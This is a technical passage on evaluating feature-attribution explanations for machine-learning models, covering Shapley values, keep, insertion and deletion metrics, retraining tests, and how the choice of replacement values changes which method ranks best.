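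Chen and colleagues used gene-expression data from leukaemia patients to test Shapley values as a way of learning about the world. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes, and fitted a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. The lasso tends to pick one gene from a correlated group, and that gene may not be the one that affects the response. Ranking genes by conditional Shapley values recovered more of the 40 than ranking by marginal values, because conditional values share credit among correlated genes.

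Changing the model to an elastic net, which spreads its coefficients over correlated genes, worked about as well with marginal values. Fitting it took seconds, while estimating the quantities needed for the conditional values took six hours. This is a good argument for letting the model spread credit among correlated features and using the explanation only to describe the model.

The choice between marginal and conditional values was still disputed in 2026. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a July survey of methods, recommends marginal values for debugging and conditional values for measuring how well features predict under the observed data. It also reports the opposing view of Aas, Jullum and Løland, who prefer conditional values in risk management because marginal ones can give implausibly large scores to highly correlated features. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations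 as feature importance measures* (2020) finds serious faults in both, because conditional values require an additional model of how the features are related and marginal values depend on inputs outside the data.

Keep metrics are supposed to test faithfulness, and resampling fits that aim better than imputation. But if the kept and hidden features are strongly correlated, most of the resampled outputs come from inputs unlike the training data, so a large area under the curve may be weak evidence of how the model behaves on real patients.

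### Sampling from the conditional distribution

Conditional sampling estimates the conditional expectation by averaging the outputs over many draws of the hidden features. Unlike imputation, it preserves the spread of the hidden values, so it works for non-linear models. If the features are normal, the draws have the imputed values as their mean and the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_{\bar S \mid S} = \Sigma_{\bar S \bar S} - \Sigma_{\bar S S}\, \Sigma_{SS}^{-1}\, \Sigma_{S \bar S}$$

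In the blood-pressure example, this means drawing values with a mean of 144 and a standard deviation of 16. The squared term then averages 2.08, as it should.

Real features are rarely normal. Janzing and colleagues describe an alternative by Aas and colleagues that gives each training row a weight according to how close it is to the patient on the kept features:

$$w_i = \exp\left(-\frac{\text{dist}_S(x, x^{(i)})^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

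The evaluator fills in the hidden features from each row and takes a weighted average of the outputs. A very large $\sigma$ weights all rows equally, which is resampling, while a small $\sigma$ restricts the average to the closest rows. When many features are kept, few or no rows are close to the patient, so the method works best with few features. Frye and colleagues instead train a generative model to produce the hidden values, which extends to larger datasets but adds a second model that may be wrong.

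Synthetic data avoid the estimation problem, because the researcher knows the distribution. *Synthetic Benchmarks for Scientific Research in Explainable Machine Learning* (Liu, Khandagale and colleagues, 2021) presents XAI-Bench, a collection of such datasets with code for testing explanation methods. The features follow normal, mixture-of-normals or multinomial distributions, and the user can change the correlations between features. The code computes both marginal and conditional expectations, so a researcher can run the same test with each.

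XAI-Bench includes five measures. Monotonicity, the one most similar to the keep metrics, restores features in the order of their scores and checks whether the sizes of successive changes in the output follow that order. Another measure computes the correlation between an attribution and the exact Shapley values, but the computation grows exponentially with the number of features and would be infeasible for the 333 features of the kidney data.

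Results on synthetic data may not carry over to hospital records, whose correlations are more complicated. Liu and colleagues partly address this by showing how to build a synthetic dataset that resembles a real one. The comparison is exact on the synthetic dataset, but its relevance to the real one depends on how closely the two match.

### Models that accept missing inputs

Instead of filling in hidden features, an evaluator can use a model that works without them. Suppose we train a second model $g$ to reproduce the full output $f(X)$ when it can see only the features in $S$. For squared error, the best possible prediction is the average output among inputs with the same visible features:

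$$g(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

A well-trained $g$ therefore returns the conditional expectation directly, with a single output per altered input and no model of the hidden features.

Covert, Kim and Lee (2022), in *Learning to Estimate Shapley Values with Vision Transformers*, did this for image classifiers that divide each picture into 196 patches. These classifiers can ignore a patch completely, so the evaluator doesn't need to replace it. They fine-tuned the classifiers on images with random patches missing, using a loss suited to class probabilities that has the same optimum. Without fine-tuning, most ways of hiding patches worked well when less than 25% of the patches were missing. When more were missing, the predictions of the models without fine-tuning moved further from the full-image predictions, while those of the fine-tuned models stayed closest.

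The keep metrics start with every feature hidden, so much of their curve lies in the range where fine-tuning mattered. But a test on the fine-tuned network shows how the original model behaves only if $g$ is accurate. Training on random sets of features may also leave $g$ less accurate on the sets that an attribution selects. And because $g$ returns a conditional expectation, it gives credit to features that the original model ignores, such as the total $t$ in the earlier example.

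### Retraining on the altered data

Retraining also exposes the model to hidden features, but it uses the true labels instead of the original model's outputs. The best-known version is ROAR (remove and retrain), from *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018). The evaluator hides the top-ranked features in every training and test input, trains a new model from scratch on the altered data, and measures its accuracy. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the top-ranked features were important. Unfamiliar inputs cannot cause the drop, because the new model was trained on inputs altered in the same way. The original experiments used five training runs for each explanation method and fraction of features hidden, since results vary between runs.

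Keep absolute can also be combined with retraining. In a catalogue of explanation metrics, DFKI, the German research centre for artificial intelligence, describes studies that train a new model only on the features an attribution ranks highest.

Retraining fails when features are redundant. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal and the original model uses only $x_1$, a faithful attribution ranks $x_1$ first. A model retrained with $x_1$ hidden learns to use $x_2$ and is just as accurate, so the test wrongly suggests that $x_1$ did not matter. The ROAR paper acknowledges that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant features are gone.

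The choice of hidden features can also reveal the label. Suppose an attribution ranks blood pressure first only for high-risk patients. Hiding the top feature then removes blood pressure for exactly those patients, and the retrained model can identify them by the missing value. Covert and colleagues suspected a similar leak in their images, where the positions of the missing patches may reveal the object's shape. Their method had performed best with the fine-tuned classifier, but several others did better after retraining. When they retrained without information about the position of each patch, their method again produced the fastest fall when few patches were removed. They had an interest in explaining away the poor result, but the second experiment supports their explanation.

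*On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023; later version at a 2026 workshop in Seoul) reports that ROAR also tends to favour blurry heatmaps. ROAD, a related test that avoids retraining, has the same bias. Making the altered inputs more familiar to the model or more realistic is therefore not enough to make a test fair.

Retraining measures how informative the features are, much as conditional Shapley values do. Frye and colleagues demonstrated this with survey data on drug use. They trained 1,024 random forests, one for every subset of ten features, and computed Shapley values from the forests' accuracy. These values agreed with the conditional Shapley values of a single forest trained on all ten features. For an ideal model, the two calculations measure the same thing, because averaging the model's probabilities over the hidden features gives the best prediction from the kept ones.

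DFKI adds that retraining measures the average usefulness of the features an explanation method selects, and does not directly test the explanation for any one patient. Retraining also takes a lot of computation. With eleven fractions and ten data splits, a single explanation method could need up to 110 trained models, as well as attributions for all the training inputs.

Lundberg and colleagues considered retraining for the TreeExplainer study but left it out. They called retraining metrics informative but wrote that these "can produce misleading results in certain situations". They did not name the situations, but redundant features would be one, and hospital data contain many of them.

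### What each way of hiding assumes

For each way of hiding features, the table lists conditions that guarantee it gives the conditional expectation. A method can also give the right value by coincidence when its conditions do not hold. Resampling here means copying whole training rows.

| Way of hiding | Condition on the model | Condition on the features | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean masking | Linear in the hidden features | The kept features do not change the means of the hidden ones | Accurate means |
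| Resampling | None | The hidden features are independent of the kept ones | Enough random rows |
| Imputation | Linear in the hidden features | The means of the hidden features are a linear function of the kept ones, as in a multivariate normal distribution | Accurate means and covariances |
| Conditional sampling | None | None, if the conditional distribution is known | An accurate conditional distribution and enough draws |

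## What ordering gives the largest area

An attribution affects the keep-positive area only through the order of its scores and their signs. The signs determine which features stay hidden. Sorting by Shapley value gives the largest possible area if every feature has a fixed effect on the output, but another order can give a larger one if features interact.

### When every feature adds a fixed amount

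Suppose that a model has $d$ features and that keeping feature $i$ adds a fixed amount $c_i$ to the output, whichever other features are kept. The curve has a point for each number of kept features from 0 to $d$. A feature with rank $r_i$ (1 for the first to be restored) adds $c_i$ to every point from $r_i$ onwards. In the trapezoid rule, the last point has a weight of $1/(2d)$ and the others from $r_i$ onwards have $1/d$ each, so these weights add up to $(d - r_i + \tfrac12)/d$. The area is therefore

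$$A = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{i\ \text{kept}} c_i\, \frac{d - r_i + \tfrac12}{d}$$

For the Shapley values in the earlier three-feature example, this gives 2.5 + 2 × 2.5/3 + 1.5 × 1.5/3 = 4.92, as before.

If a feature comes just before one with a larger amount, swapping the two raises the area by the difference between their amounts divided by $d$. The best order therefore runs from the largest amount to the smallest. This puts any features with negative amounts at the end, and hiding them one at a time, starting with the last, raises the area each time. Restoring a hidden feature with a positive amount after the others also raises the area. Keeping exactly the features with positive amounts, from largest to smallest, therefore gives the largest area.

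This is the Shapley order, because each feature's effect is $c_i$ in every order, and its average effect is therefore also $c_i$. With eleven fractions instead of $d + 1$ points, the order of features within a step doesn't affect the area, but the sorted order still gives the largest area.

The Shapley values must be computed with the same method of hiding features that the test uses. In the earlier threshold example, Shapley values computed by resampling could score worse than a faulty attribution when the test uses masking.

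### Why the sizes of the scores do not matter

The formula contains ranks but no scores, so (2, 1.5, −1) and (100, 0.01, −7) both get 4.92. Ignoring ties, keep positive can distinguish only 16 kinds of attribution for three features: one that keeps no features, three that keep one, six that keep two and six that keep all three. Insertion can distinguish only the six orders of the features.

*Stability Bands for Feature Attribution* (2026) compares SHAP, LIME (which fits a simple linear model around the input) and the nucleolus (another rule from game theory for dividing credit) on a model of log prices. All three ranked the features identically, so they had the same deletion score of 0.980, compared with 0.666 for a random order. But they differed in how evenly they spread the credit. The Gini coefficient of the feature scores, which is higher when a few features get most of the credit, ranged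 from 0.531 for LIME to 0.616 for the nucleolus.

*Attribution Quality Metrics with Magnitude Alignment* proposes adding a penalty when the sizes of the scores do not match how much the output changes. For Shapley values, SHAP's explanation error already checks these sizes.

### How redundancy changes the best order

Suppose the output is 4 if feature 1 or feature 2 is kept, plus 3 if feature 3 is kept. One such model is $4\max(x_1, x_2) + 3x_3$ for the input (1, 1, 1), with hidden features set to 0. Whichever of features 1 and 2 comes first adds 4 and the other adds nothing, so each has a Shapley value of 2. Feature 3 always adds 3, so its Shapley value is 3.

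The table shows the results when the evaluator keeps or removes the features in three different orders. A large area is good for keeping, and a small one is good for removing.

| Order | Curve when keeping | Area | Curve when removing | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 1, 2 (Shapley) | 0, 3, 7, 7 | 4.50 | 7, 4, 4, 0 | 3.83 |
| 1, 3, 2 | 0, 4, 7, 7 | 4.83 | 7, 7, 4, 0 | 4.83 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 0, 4, 4, 7 | 3.83 | 7, 7, 3, 0 | 4.50 |

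The Shapley order is best for removing features but not for keeping them. If only one feature can be kept, feature 1 is the better choice because it adds 4 by itself. But removing feature 1 first changes nothing, because feature 2 still supplies the 4 points.

The attribution (4, 0, 3) gets the maximum keep-positive area of 4.83, even though it gives feature 2 no credit and the model treats features 1 and 2 exactly alike. So a larger area does not always mean a more faithful attribution.

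With keep positive, Shapley values can fail to give the largest area even when there are only two features. Suppose the output is 0 with neither feature kept, 4 with only one kept (whichever it is) and 3 with both. Both Shapley values are 1.5, so keep positive restores both features and the area is 2.75. A negative score for one of them would keep it hidden and raise the area to 3.

### The general formula with interactions

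Hama and colleagues derived a formula for the insertion area that covers any interaction. They compare an input with one fixed reference input and split the change in output into parts. For a set of features $u$, the part $\Delta_u$ appears only when all members of $u$ are present:

$$\Delta_u = \sum_{w \subseteq u} (-1)^{|u| - |w|}\, v(w)$$

In the redundancy example, $\Delta_1 = \Delta_2 = 4$ and $\Delta_3 = 3$. Features 1 and 2 together add 4 rather than 8, so $\Delta_{\{1,2\}} = -4$.

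Each part enters the curve when the evaluator restores the last member of its set. If $\lceil u \rceil$ is the rank of that member, the area is

$$A = v(\varnothing) + \sum_{u \neq \varnothing} \Delta_u\, \frac{d - \lceil u \rceil + \tfrac12}{d}$$

Hama and colleagues add up the heights of all the points instead of using the trapezoidal rule. For insertion, this does not affect comparisons between orders, because every curve has the same two endpoints.

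To give a large area, an ordering must put every member of a set with a positive interaction early, and at least one member of a set with a negative interaction late. The Shapley value instead divides each $\Delta_u$ equally among the members of $u$, regardless of their ranks.

In the paper's counterexample, the separate effects of three features are 3, 2 and 1, and features 1 and 2 have an interaction of $A_{12}$. The Shapley values are $3 + A_{12}/2$, $2 + A_{12}/2$ and 1. If $A_{12}$ is between −2 and −1, feature 2 has a larger Shapley value than feature 3. But once feature 1 is present, feature 2 adds only $2 + A_{12}$, which is less than 1, so feature 3 should come next. With $A_{12} = -1.5$, the Shapley order 1, 2, 3 gives an area of 2.92, and the order 1, 3, 2 gives 3.08.

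A counterexample for insertion needs at least three features. With two features, the Shapley values differ by $v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\})$, and the order only determines which of these two outputs is the middle point of the curve. Inserting the feature with the larger Shapley value first therefore gives the largest area.

### Increasing functions of a sum

Hama and colleagues also prove that some models with interactions have no such conflict. The Shapley order gives the largest insertion area if the output is a strictly increasing function of a sum of separate feature effects:

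$$v(S) = h\Big(\gamma_0 + \sum_{i \in S} \gamma_i\Big)$$

In logistic regression, for example, the log-odds are a sum, and $h$ converts them into a probability. Suppose the log-odds start at −3 and two features add 3 and 1. On the probability scale, the smaller feature adds 0.07 if it comes first and 0.23 if it comes second, so the features interact. But the curve is still higher with the larger feature first (0.05, 0.50, 0.73) than with the smaller one first (0.05, 0.12, 0.73).

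The proof compares two features with $\gamma_i > \gamma_j$. Adding $i$ to any set that contains neither of them gives a higher output than adding $j$, so $i$ has the larger Shapley value. If $j$ comes immediately before $i$ in an order, swapping them raises one point on the curve and leaves the others unchanged. The best order therefore ranks the features from largest to smallest $\gamma$, which is also their order by Shapley value. The result extends to keep positive, because each Shapley value has the same sign as its $\gamma$ and a feature with a negative $\gamma$ always lowers the output.

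If $h$ is differentiable with a positive slope, integrated gradients also finds the best order. Log-linear models and naive Bayes classifiers also meet the condition.

The proof assumes a fixed reference, such as the training means. Under resampling, the average probability over many rows may not be an increasing function of a sum, so the guarantee may fail for probabilities. It still holds for the log-odds of a logistic regression, because they are still a sum after averaging.

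### Random orders and the straight line

An insertion area is hard to interpret without a reference point, especially in regression, where neither end of the curve has to be near zero. Hama and colleagues therefore subtract the area under a straight line between the two ends. The difference is positive if the output rises early. The line is the same for every insertion order, so subtracting its area does not change which order is best.

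If there are no interactions, a random order has an expected area of zero above the line. With interactions, it generally does not. A set of $|u|$ features has its last member at an average rank of $|u|(d+1)/(|u|+1)$, which is later than the middle if the set has more than one member. The expected area of a random order above the line is therefore

$$\frac{d+1}{2d} \sum_{|u| \geq 2} \frac{1 - |u|}{1 + |u|}\, \Delta_u$$

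In the redundancy example, this is (4/6) × (−1/3) × (−4) = 0.89. The area under the line is 3.5, so a random order scores 4.39 on average. An attribution that scored 4.2 would be above the line but worse than the average random order.

For deletion, Hama and colleagues first change the features they expect to lower the output most, and measure the area below the line. When features are changed in random order, the expected insertion and deletion areas sum to zero, regardless of interactions. Hama and colleagues suggest adding the two areas when there is no reason to prefer one test.

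For keep positive, whose curves can end at different heights, the average area for random scores can serve as the reference instead.

### Six methods on two datasets

Hama and colleagues compared six attribution methods on two neural networks. One predicted the prices of 391 houses in Bangalore that were not in its training data. The other used 16 measurements to predict the combined mass of two electrons in each of 2,000 collisions recorded at CERN. The attribution methods included Kernel SHAP, which estimates Shapley values for any model, and two simple methods based on the slope of the output with respect to each feature.

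The main tests used a real reference that was similar to the input but had a very different prediction. For houses, the reference also had to differ from the input in at least 12 features. A second reference for the collisions set every measurement to its average. The table shows the mean insertion areas above the line, in tens of millions of rupees for houses and in GeV (gigaelectronvolts) for collisions.

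| Method | Houses | Collisions, real reference | Collisions, average reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel SHAP | 0.628 | 18.5 | 23.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.572 | 18.3 | 21.5 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.548 | 18.1 | 21.3 |
| LIME | 0.499 | 17.3 | 11.9 |
| Input × slope | 0.206 | 7.6 | 21.6 |
| Slope alone | −0.093 | −1.3 | 4.8 |
| Random order | −0.020 | −0.4 | 4.2 |

These areas are sums over the features, so dividing the Kernel SHAP area for houses by the 38 features gives the curve's average height above the line, about 165,000 rupees.

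Kernel SHAP had the largest mean area in seven of eight comparisons, including those that used deletion or a third choice of reference, random pairs of collisions. The exception was deletion on the house data, where Kernel SHAP, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT were practically tied. Integrated gradients was usually close behind and much faster.

With the average reference, the random orders had mean areas of 4.2 for insertion and −4.3 for deletion, which nearly cancel, as the theory predicts. The slope alone had an area of 4.8 on that insertion test, so it did little better than chance.

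The four leading methods in the house test used the same reference inputs as the test, while the two slope methods used none. Hama and colleagues say the slope methods' lower scores are therefore unsurprising. The comparison supports Kernel SHAP for explaining a change from a particular reference, but it is weaker evidence about explanations that use another reference.

### Searching for the best order

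The scores of existing methods do not show how much higher a score could be, so Wang and Wang (2024), in *Benchmarking Deletion Metrics with the Principled Explanations*, search for the order with the best score. They prove that attributions with the same order always get the same score. They also prove that deleting the least relevant features first gives the same area as inserting the most relevant first, if both tests use the same replacements. This is because the two tests then run the model on the same altered inputs in reverse order.

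Two kinds of search were used to find the best order. The greedy search deletes features one by one, choosing the feature that gives the best output at each step. It finds the best order if the features' effects are additive. Simulated annealing starts with a random order and repeatedly swaps two features. It keeps every swap that improves the result. To avoid getting stuck in a local optimum, it also accepts some swaps that make the result worse, but fewer as the search goes on.

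Choosing the best feature at each step can miss the largest area when some features work only together. Suppose features 1 and 2 add 6 together but nothing alone, while feature 3 adds 2.5. A greedy keep search chooses feature 3 first and gets an area of 3.08. The order 1, 2, 3 gives 3.42, although its first step adds nothing.

In their main experiment, Wang and Wang divided each image into 49 patches and explained ResNet-18, an image classifier. The score was the area when deleting the least relevant patches first minus the area when deleting the most relevant first, so a higher score is better.

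| Method | Score | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated annealing, 5,000 steps | 31.69 | 201 |
| Simulated annealing, 100 steps | 28.42 | 4.1 |
| Greedy search | 27.09 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM, the best of eight existing methods | 16.24 | 0.005 |

Grad-CAM, which makes heatmaps from the later layers of a network, scored only about half as high as the best order found. Some of the gap arose because the search found patches whose deletion raised the probability of the class, sometimes substantially.

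With smaller patches, the best orders looked more like noise, and deleting the same area in random patches lowered the output faster. Wang and Wang attribute both results to inputs unlike the training data. They recommend deleting patches rather than pixels, and prefer deleting the least relevant first, which is equivalent to keeping the most relevant first. They argue that an order can score well on a test that rewards a fast fall in the output by making the image unfamiliar to the model.

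The output scale also mattered. When scored on probabilities, an order optimised for the class's logit (its raw score before conversion to a probability) got 24.98 instead of 31.69. In a model with many classes, a class's probability also depends on the logits of the other classes.

Wang and Wang call the best order the "principled explanation" for the metric, but they ask whether it is the explanation people want. The redundancy example gives a reason for doubt, since the best keep order puts one of two identical features first and the other last.

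### Finding the exact maximum

Wang and Wang claim that finding the best order is NP-hard, which would mean that no known algorithm is fast for every large problem. The claim may be true, but their proof has a gap because it lets a model's output depend on the order in which features are deleted, when it depends only on which features are deleted.

For a small number of features, there is no need to try every order. Let $B(S)$ be the largest possible sum of outputs on the way from nothing kept to the set $S$. The last feature restored must be some member of $S$, so

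$$B(S) = v(S) + \max_{i \in S} B(S \setminus \{i\}), \qquad B(\varnothing) = v(\varnothing)$$

Working from small feature sets to large ones finds the best insertion order using $2^d$ model outputs, without searching all $d!$ orders. For 16 features, that means computing 65,536 outputs instead of searching about 21 trillion orders. Hama and colleagues had already computed all 65,536 outputs for each collision to get exact Shapley values, so they could have used them to measure how far each method was from the maximum.

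Wang and Wang instead compared their search on 16 patches with an upper limit, which they computed by finding the best set of each size separately. Simulated annealing came very close to this limit. An order can reach it only if the best sets are nested, each containing the one before. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, prove that if the best sets are nested, the order with the largest area gives the best set of every size. The best sets in the redundancy example are nested: {1}, {1, 3}, {1, 2, 3}. In the example where features 1 and 2 work only together, the best single feature is 3 but the best pair is {1, 2}, so no order can be best at every size.

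Møller and colleagues also train a neural network to produce attributions with large areas. Because the network is trained for this, a high score on the same kind of area is weak independent evidence of faithfulness. They also report good results on other measures, such as whether attributions change when the model's parameters are randomised.

### What averages and rescaled scores hide

An average area can hide which method is better for most patients. Suppose that method A beats method B by 0.01 for 99 patients and loses by 2 for one. B then has the larger average area. A real outlier occurred among the random pairs of collisions, where one pair had an insertion area above 150 GeV, about five times the average for Kernel SHAP, because the model gave extreme outputs for artificial inputs between the two collisions. Reporting the share of inputs on which each method wins, as well as the average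 difference, would reveal such cases.

The main figure of *Explainable AI for Trees* rescales scores between the worst and best method. This hides the size of the gaps and also makes each score depend on the other methods in the comparison. If three methods have areas of 4.92, 4.90 and 4.89, their rescaled scores are 1, 0.33 and 0. Adding random scores with an area of 3.33 to the comparison changes these to 1, 0.99 and 0.98, although the three methods' areas have not changed. The best method always gets 1, even if a much better order exists.

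Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, rescale between the lowest and highest scores that any order can reach for the same model and input:

$$\text{normalised score} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}$$

Edin and colleagues illustrate the need for rescaling with two linear models that both output 1 for the input (1, 1, 1, 1). The first has coefficients of 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4, and the second has 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2. The correct attributions get AOPC scores of 0.75 and 0.90, because the second model relies mostly on one feature. After rescaling, both get 1. In experiments with language models on the same dataset, the highest possible score averaged 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so they could not tell from raw scores which model had the more faithful explanations.

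For long texts, a beam search estimates the limits by building orders one feature at a time and keeping only the most promising ones.

Rescaling each input separately can also change which method has the higher average. Suppose the possible scores run from 0 to 10 for one patient and from 0 to 1 for another. Method A scores 9 and 1, and method B scores 10 and 0.5. B has the higher raw average (5.25 against 5), but A has the higher rescaled average (0.95 against 0.75). Rescaling gives both patients equal weight, which is a disadvantage if the second patient's range is mostly noise.

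Even with exact limits, the rescaled score measures only how close an order comes to the best score. In the redundancy example, insertion areas range from 3.83 to 4.83. The Shapley values get a rescaled score of 0.67, while the attribution that gives feature 2 no credit gets 1.

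## How explanation methods have scored, and how the choice of hiding affects the result

*Explainable AI for Trees*, which introduced the keep metrics, compares eight explanation methods on three types of model and three datasets. TreeExplainer ranks first overall on each dataset, but it and the metrics both work by hiding features, so its lead may partly reflect their shared design. Later studies used insertion and deletion tests instead of the keep metrics, and changing what replaced a hidden feature in those tests often changed the ranking of the methods.

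### The TreeExplainer benchmark

The main dataset covers 3,939 patients with chronic kidney disease over 10,745 visits and has 333 features. The other two datasets are synthetic and have 60 features each, which are independent in one dataset and form tightly correlated groups in the other. The models are classifiers for the kidney data and regression models for the synthetic data. The captions to the synthetic results list thirteen metrics instead of 21.

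The main figure ranks the methods by overall performance, but it rescales each metric from the worst method to the best, so it does not show how much better TreeExplainer performed than the others. Eighteen further plots, one for each metric that hides features, show the curves for a random forest on the kidney data. Readers can find the margins only by measuring such curves.

Two of the remaining three metrics reward properties that TreeExplainer has by design. For consistency, Lundberg and colleagues ran no test. They graded each method on whether theory guarantees consistency exactly, only with unlimited sampling, or not at all. For local accuracy, they measured how far the sum of the scores is from the model's output, relative to the typical size of the output:

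$$\sigma = \frac{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[(f(x) - \sum_i \phi_i)^2\right]}}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\left[f(x)^2\right]}}$$

The sum of the attributions here includes the default output. A method gets a score of 1 if $\sigma$ is below one millionth, 0.9 if it is below 0.01, and 0.6 if it is between 0.05 and 0.1. TreeExplainer's attributions add up exactly to the model's output, so it gets 1 for any tree model. If overall performance is the average of the 21 rescaled results, a method that tied with TreeExplainer on everything else but got 0 on these two metrics would score about 0.1 lower overall.

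The comparison also includes the Saabas method, a close relative of TreeExplainer. It follows the input's path down each tree and credits each change in the average output to the feature at that split, so it considers features only in the order of the splits. Suppose a tree computes the earlier sickness score and splits on fever first. Suppose also that fever and cough are independent and each is present in half of the patients. For a patient with both, the average output rises from 3.5 to 6 and then to 10. Saabas gives the fever 2.5 and the cough 4, while the Shapley values are 3.25 each.

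A second tree that splits on cough first would reverse the Saabas scores, and averaging the scores from both trees would give each feature 3.25. Saabas should therefore improve as a model gains trees with different splits, and Lundberg and colleagues report that it does in the benchmark. This agreement is some evidence that the metrics detect real faults in an attribution.

They also compared the methods with human judgement, a test that does not hide features to compute its score. They asked 33 people in the United States to divide a sickness score among fever, cough and headache, for four simple models and three patients per model. They treated the most common answer as correct. The Shapley-value methods agreed with it in all 12 cases.

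Eight of these twelve cases were easy. In four, the patient had only a headache, which no model used, so there was no credit to divide. In another four, the patient had a cough but no fever. Only the last four required dividing credit between two symptoms that were both present, and Saabas disagreed with the popular answer in three of them. The study therefore supports Shapley values over Saabas for small models with interactions, but it provides little evidence about models with hundreds of features.

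### The charge of circularity

Each point on a resampled keep-positive curve is an average of marginal expectations, and marginal Shapley values are averages of differences between such expectations. If every feature adds a fixed amount to the output, marginal Shapley values produce the largest possible area. A method that defines a hidden feature differently can score lower for that reason alone. A high score may then show only that the method and the test hide features in the same way, which may have happened in the house-price comparison by Hama and colleagues.

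Covert and colleagues classify 26 explanation methods by three choices: how the method removes features, which behaviour of the model it explains, and how it summarises each feature's influence. They mix these choices to create more than 60 new methods. The same choices describe a keep metric. For example, resampled keep positive replaces removed features with values drawn from training rows, measures the model's output, and summarises the result as an area.

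An evaluator can therefore favour a method by choosing a test that removes features the same way the method does. In the earlier example with three test results and their total, the marginal Shapley values scored best under resampling and the conditional ones under imputation.

The criticism applies only partly to TreeExplainer, because its main algorithm, Tree SHAP, weights each branch of a tree by the number of training rows that reach it instead of resampling. Covert and colleagues therefore list its way of removing features as a "tree distribution", separate from the marginal one. The benchmark's plot captions use "TreeExplainer" to mean Tree SHAP.

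The difference matters when features are correlated. In the earlier example, half of the 100 patients have a fever, usually together with a cough, and the tree splits on fever first. If only the patient's fever is known, Tree SHAP follows the fever branch, where 80% of the patients cough, and returns the conditional expectation, 8.4. If only the cough is known, it weights the fever and no-fever branches equally and returns the marginal expectation, 6. The Shapley values are then 4 for the fever and 1.6 for the cough, although the two symptoms are interchangeable in both the sickness score and the data. Resampling gives 2.8 for each.

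This can lower TreeExplainer's score in a resampling test. If a cough adds 3 points instead of 2, resampling ranks the cough first, with Shapley values of 3.3 for the cough and 2.8 for the fever. Tree SHAP still ranks the fever first, with 4.15 for the fever and 1.95 for the cough. Tree SHAP's order scores lower under resampling, with a keep-positive area of 7.23, compared with 7.48 when the cough comes first. TreeExplainer's lead on correlated data therefore cannot come from a perfect match with the test. On independent data, the two ways of hiding features agree apart from sampling error, so the objection that TreeExplainer matches the test applies in full.

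TreeExplainer also led overall when the metrics included masking and imputation, which is good evidence against the narrow claim that it won only because the test resampled features. Masking is a poor match for any method that averages over the branches of a tree, and imputation favours methods that credit correlated features.

The first synthetic dataset has independent features, so imputing hidden features there is nearly the same as masking them and adds little to the test. A method can also score best overall without scoring best under every way of hiding features. All 18 hiding metrics measure how well a method predicts the change in output as features go from hidden to known, and Shapley values are averages of these same changes.

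### Tests with a different reference value

In *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020), Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues ran insertion and deletion tests on two image classifiers and a text classifier. SHAP and several other methods used zero as their reference value, while the tests replaced hidden features with random values. SHAP did poorly on most of the tests, and the researchers suspected that this mismatch was the cause.

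The researchers repeated the image tests with five fixed replacement values for hidden pixels, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The table shows the areas for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten white digits on a black background. It also gives SHAP's place among nine methods, one of which ranks the pixels at random.

| Replacement in the test | SHAP insertion | Random insertion | SHAP's place | SHAP deletion | Random deletion | SHAP's place |
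|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 657 | 121 | 3rd | 66 | 453 | 1st |
| 0.25 | 413 | 79 | 4th | 116 | 426 | 2nd |
| 0.5 | 137 | 49 | 6th | 271 | 393 | 6th |
| 0.75 | 79 | 67 | 7th | 482 | 451 | 7th |
| 1 | 90 | 81 | 7th | 648 | 496 | 7th |
| Random values | 126 | 52 | 5th | 213 | 312 | 6th |

A larger area is better for insertion, and a smaller area is better for deletion. SHAP had the best deletion score with black replacements, which match its own reference, but did worse than a random order with white replacements.

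This is partly due to the black background. A black pixel already equals SHAP's reference, so hiding it changes nothing and its score is zero. But turning a black pixel white can make a 1 look like a 7, so some background pixels matter a lot in a test with white replacements. SHAP gives them all the same score of zero, so its scores can't be used to identify which ones matter.

Hsieh and colleagues prove that the tests, like the methods, overlook any feature that equals the replacement value. Keeping or removing such a feature doesn't change the model's output, however important the feature is. In their example, a test that uses black as the replacement value overlooks a black dog. If a method and a test use the same replacement value, they overlook the same features, so the test doesn't penalize the method for missing them.

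Mean masking misses the effect of a feature when the patient's value is already average. In the earlier blood-pressure example, the risk is lowest at the mean of 120. If a patient's reading is exactly 120, masking it changes nothing, so blood pressure appears irrelevant. Resampling raises the risk by 1 point on average, which correctly shows that this patient's reading lowers the risk compared with other patients' readings.

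The effect was even larger for the text classifier, which sorted questions by topic. With random word vectors as replacements, SHAP's insertion area was 0.07, below the 0.10 for a random order. With zeros, its area was 8.63, the largest of the eight methods in that test.

On ImageNet, a dataset of photographs, the mismatch explains much less. Even with zeros as replacements, SHAP came seventh of nine on insertion, and with every other replacement it came last, behind the random order. But it was always among the top three on deletion. Hsieh and colleagues suspect that SHAP scored well on deletion because it picked pixels that disturb the network without meaning anything. Their SHAP heatmaps were noisy, so poor estimates of the Shapley values may also have contributed.

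A method that scores best on one dataset, such as kidney data, may do badly on another, even with the same metric and the same way of hiding features. On the insertion metric, with hidden features replaced by zeros, the leave-one-out method, which hides one feature at a time, ranked second of nine methods on MNIST and last on ImageNet. The rank correlation between the two datasets across all nine methods was only 0.17.

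Hsieh and colleagues included their own method, Greedy-AS, which avoids a reference value. It looks for features where a small change, chosen to mislead the model, is enough to alter the predicted class. On MNIST, it had the best insertion score with every replacement except zero, where it came fourth. The team had an interest in showing that methods with a fixed reference are unreliable, but SHAP scored below a random order regardless of how well Greedy-AS did.

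Expected gradients, which averages over many references, was steadier than SHAP on MNIST, ranking second or fifth on insertion with each of the six replacements. This is a reason to prefer many background rows to a single reference, both in an attribution method and in a test. Using many rows does not remove the problem, since features with typical values still tend to get small scores.

### Eleven ways of hiding pixels

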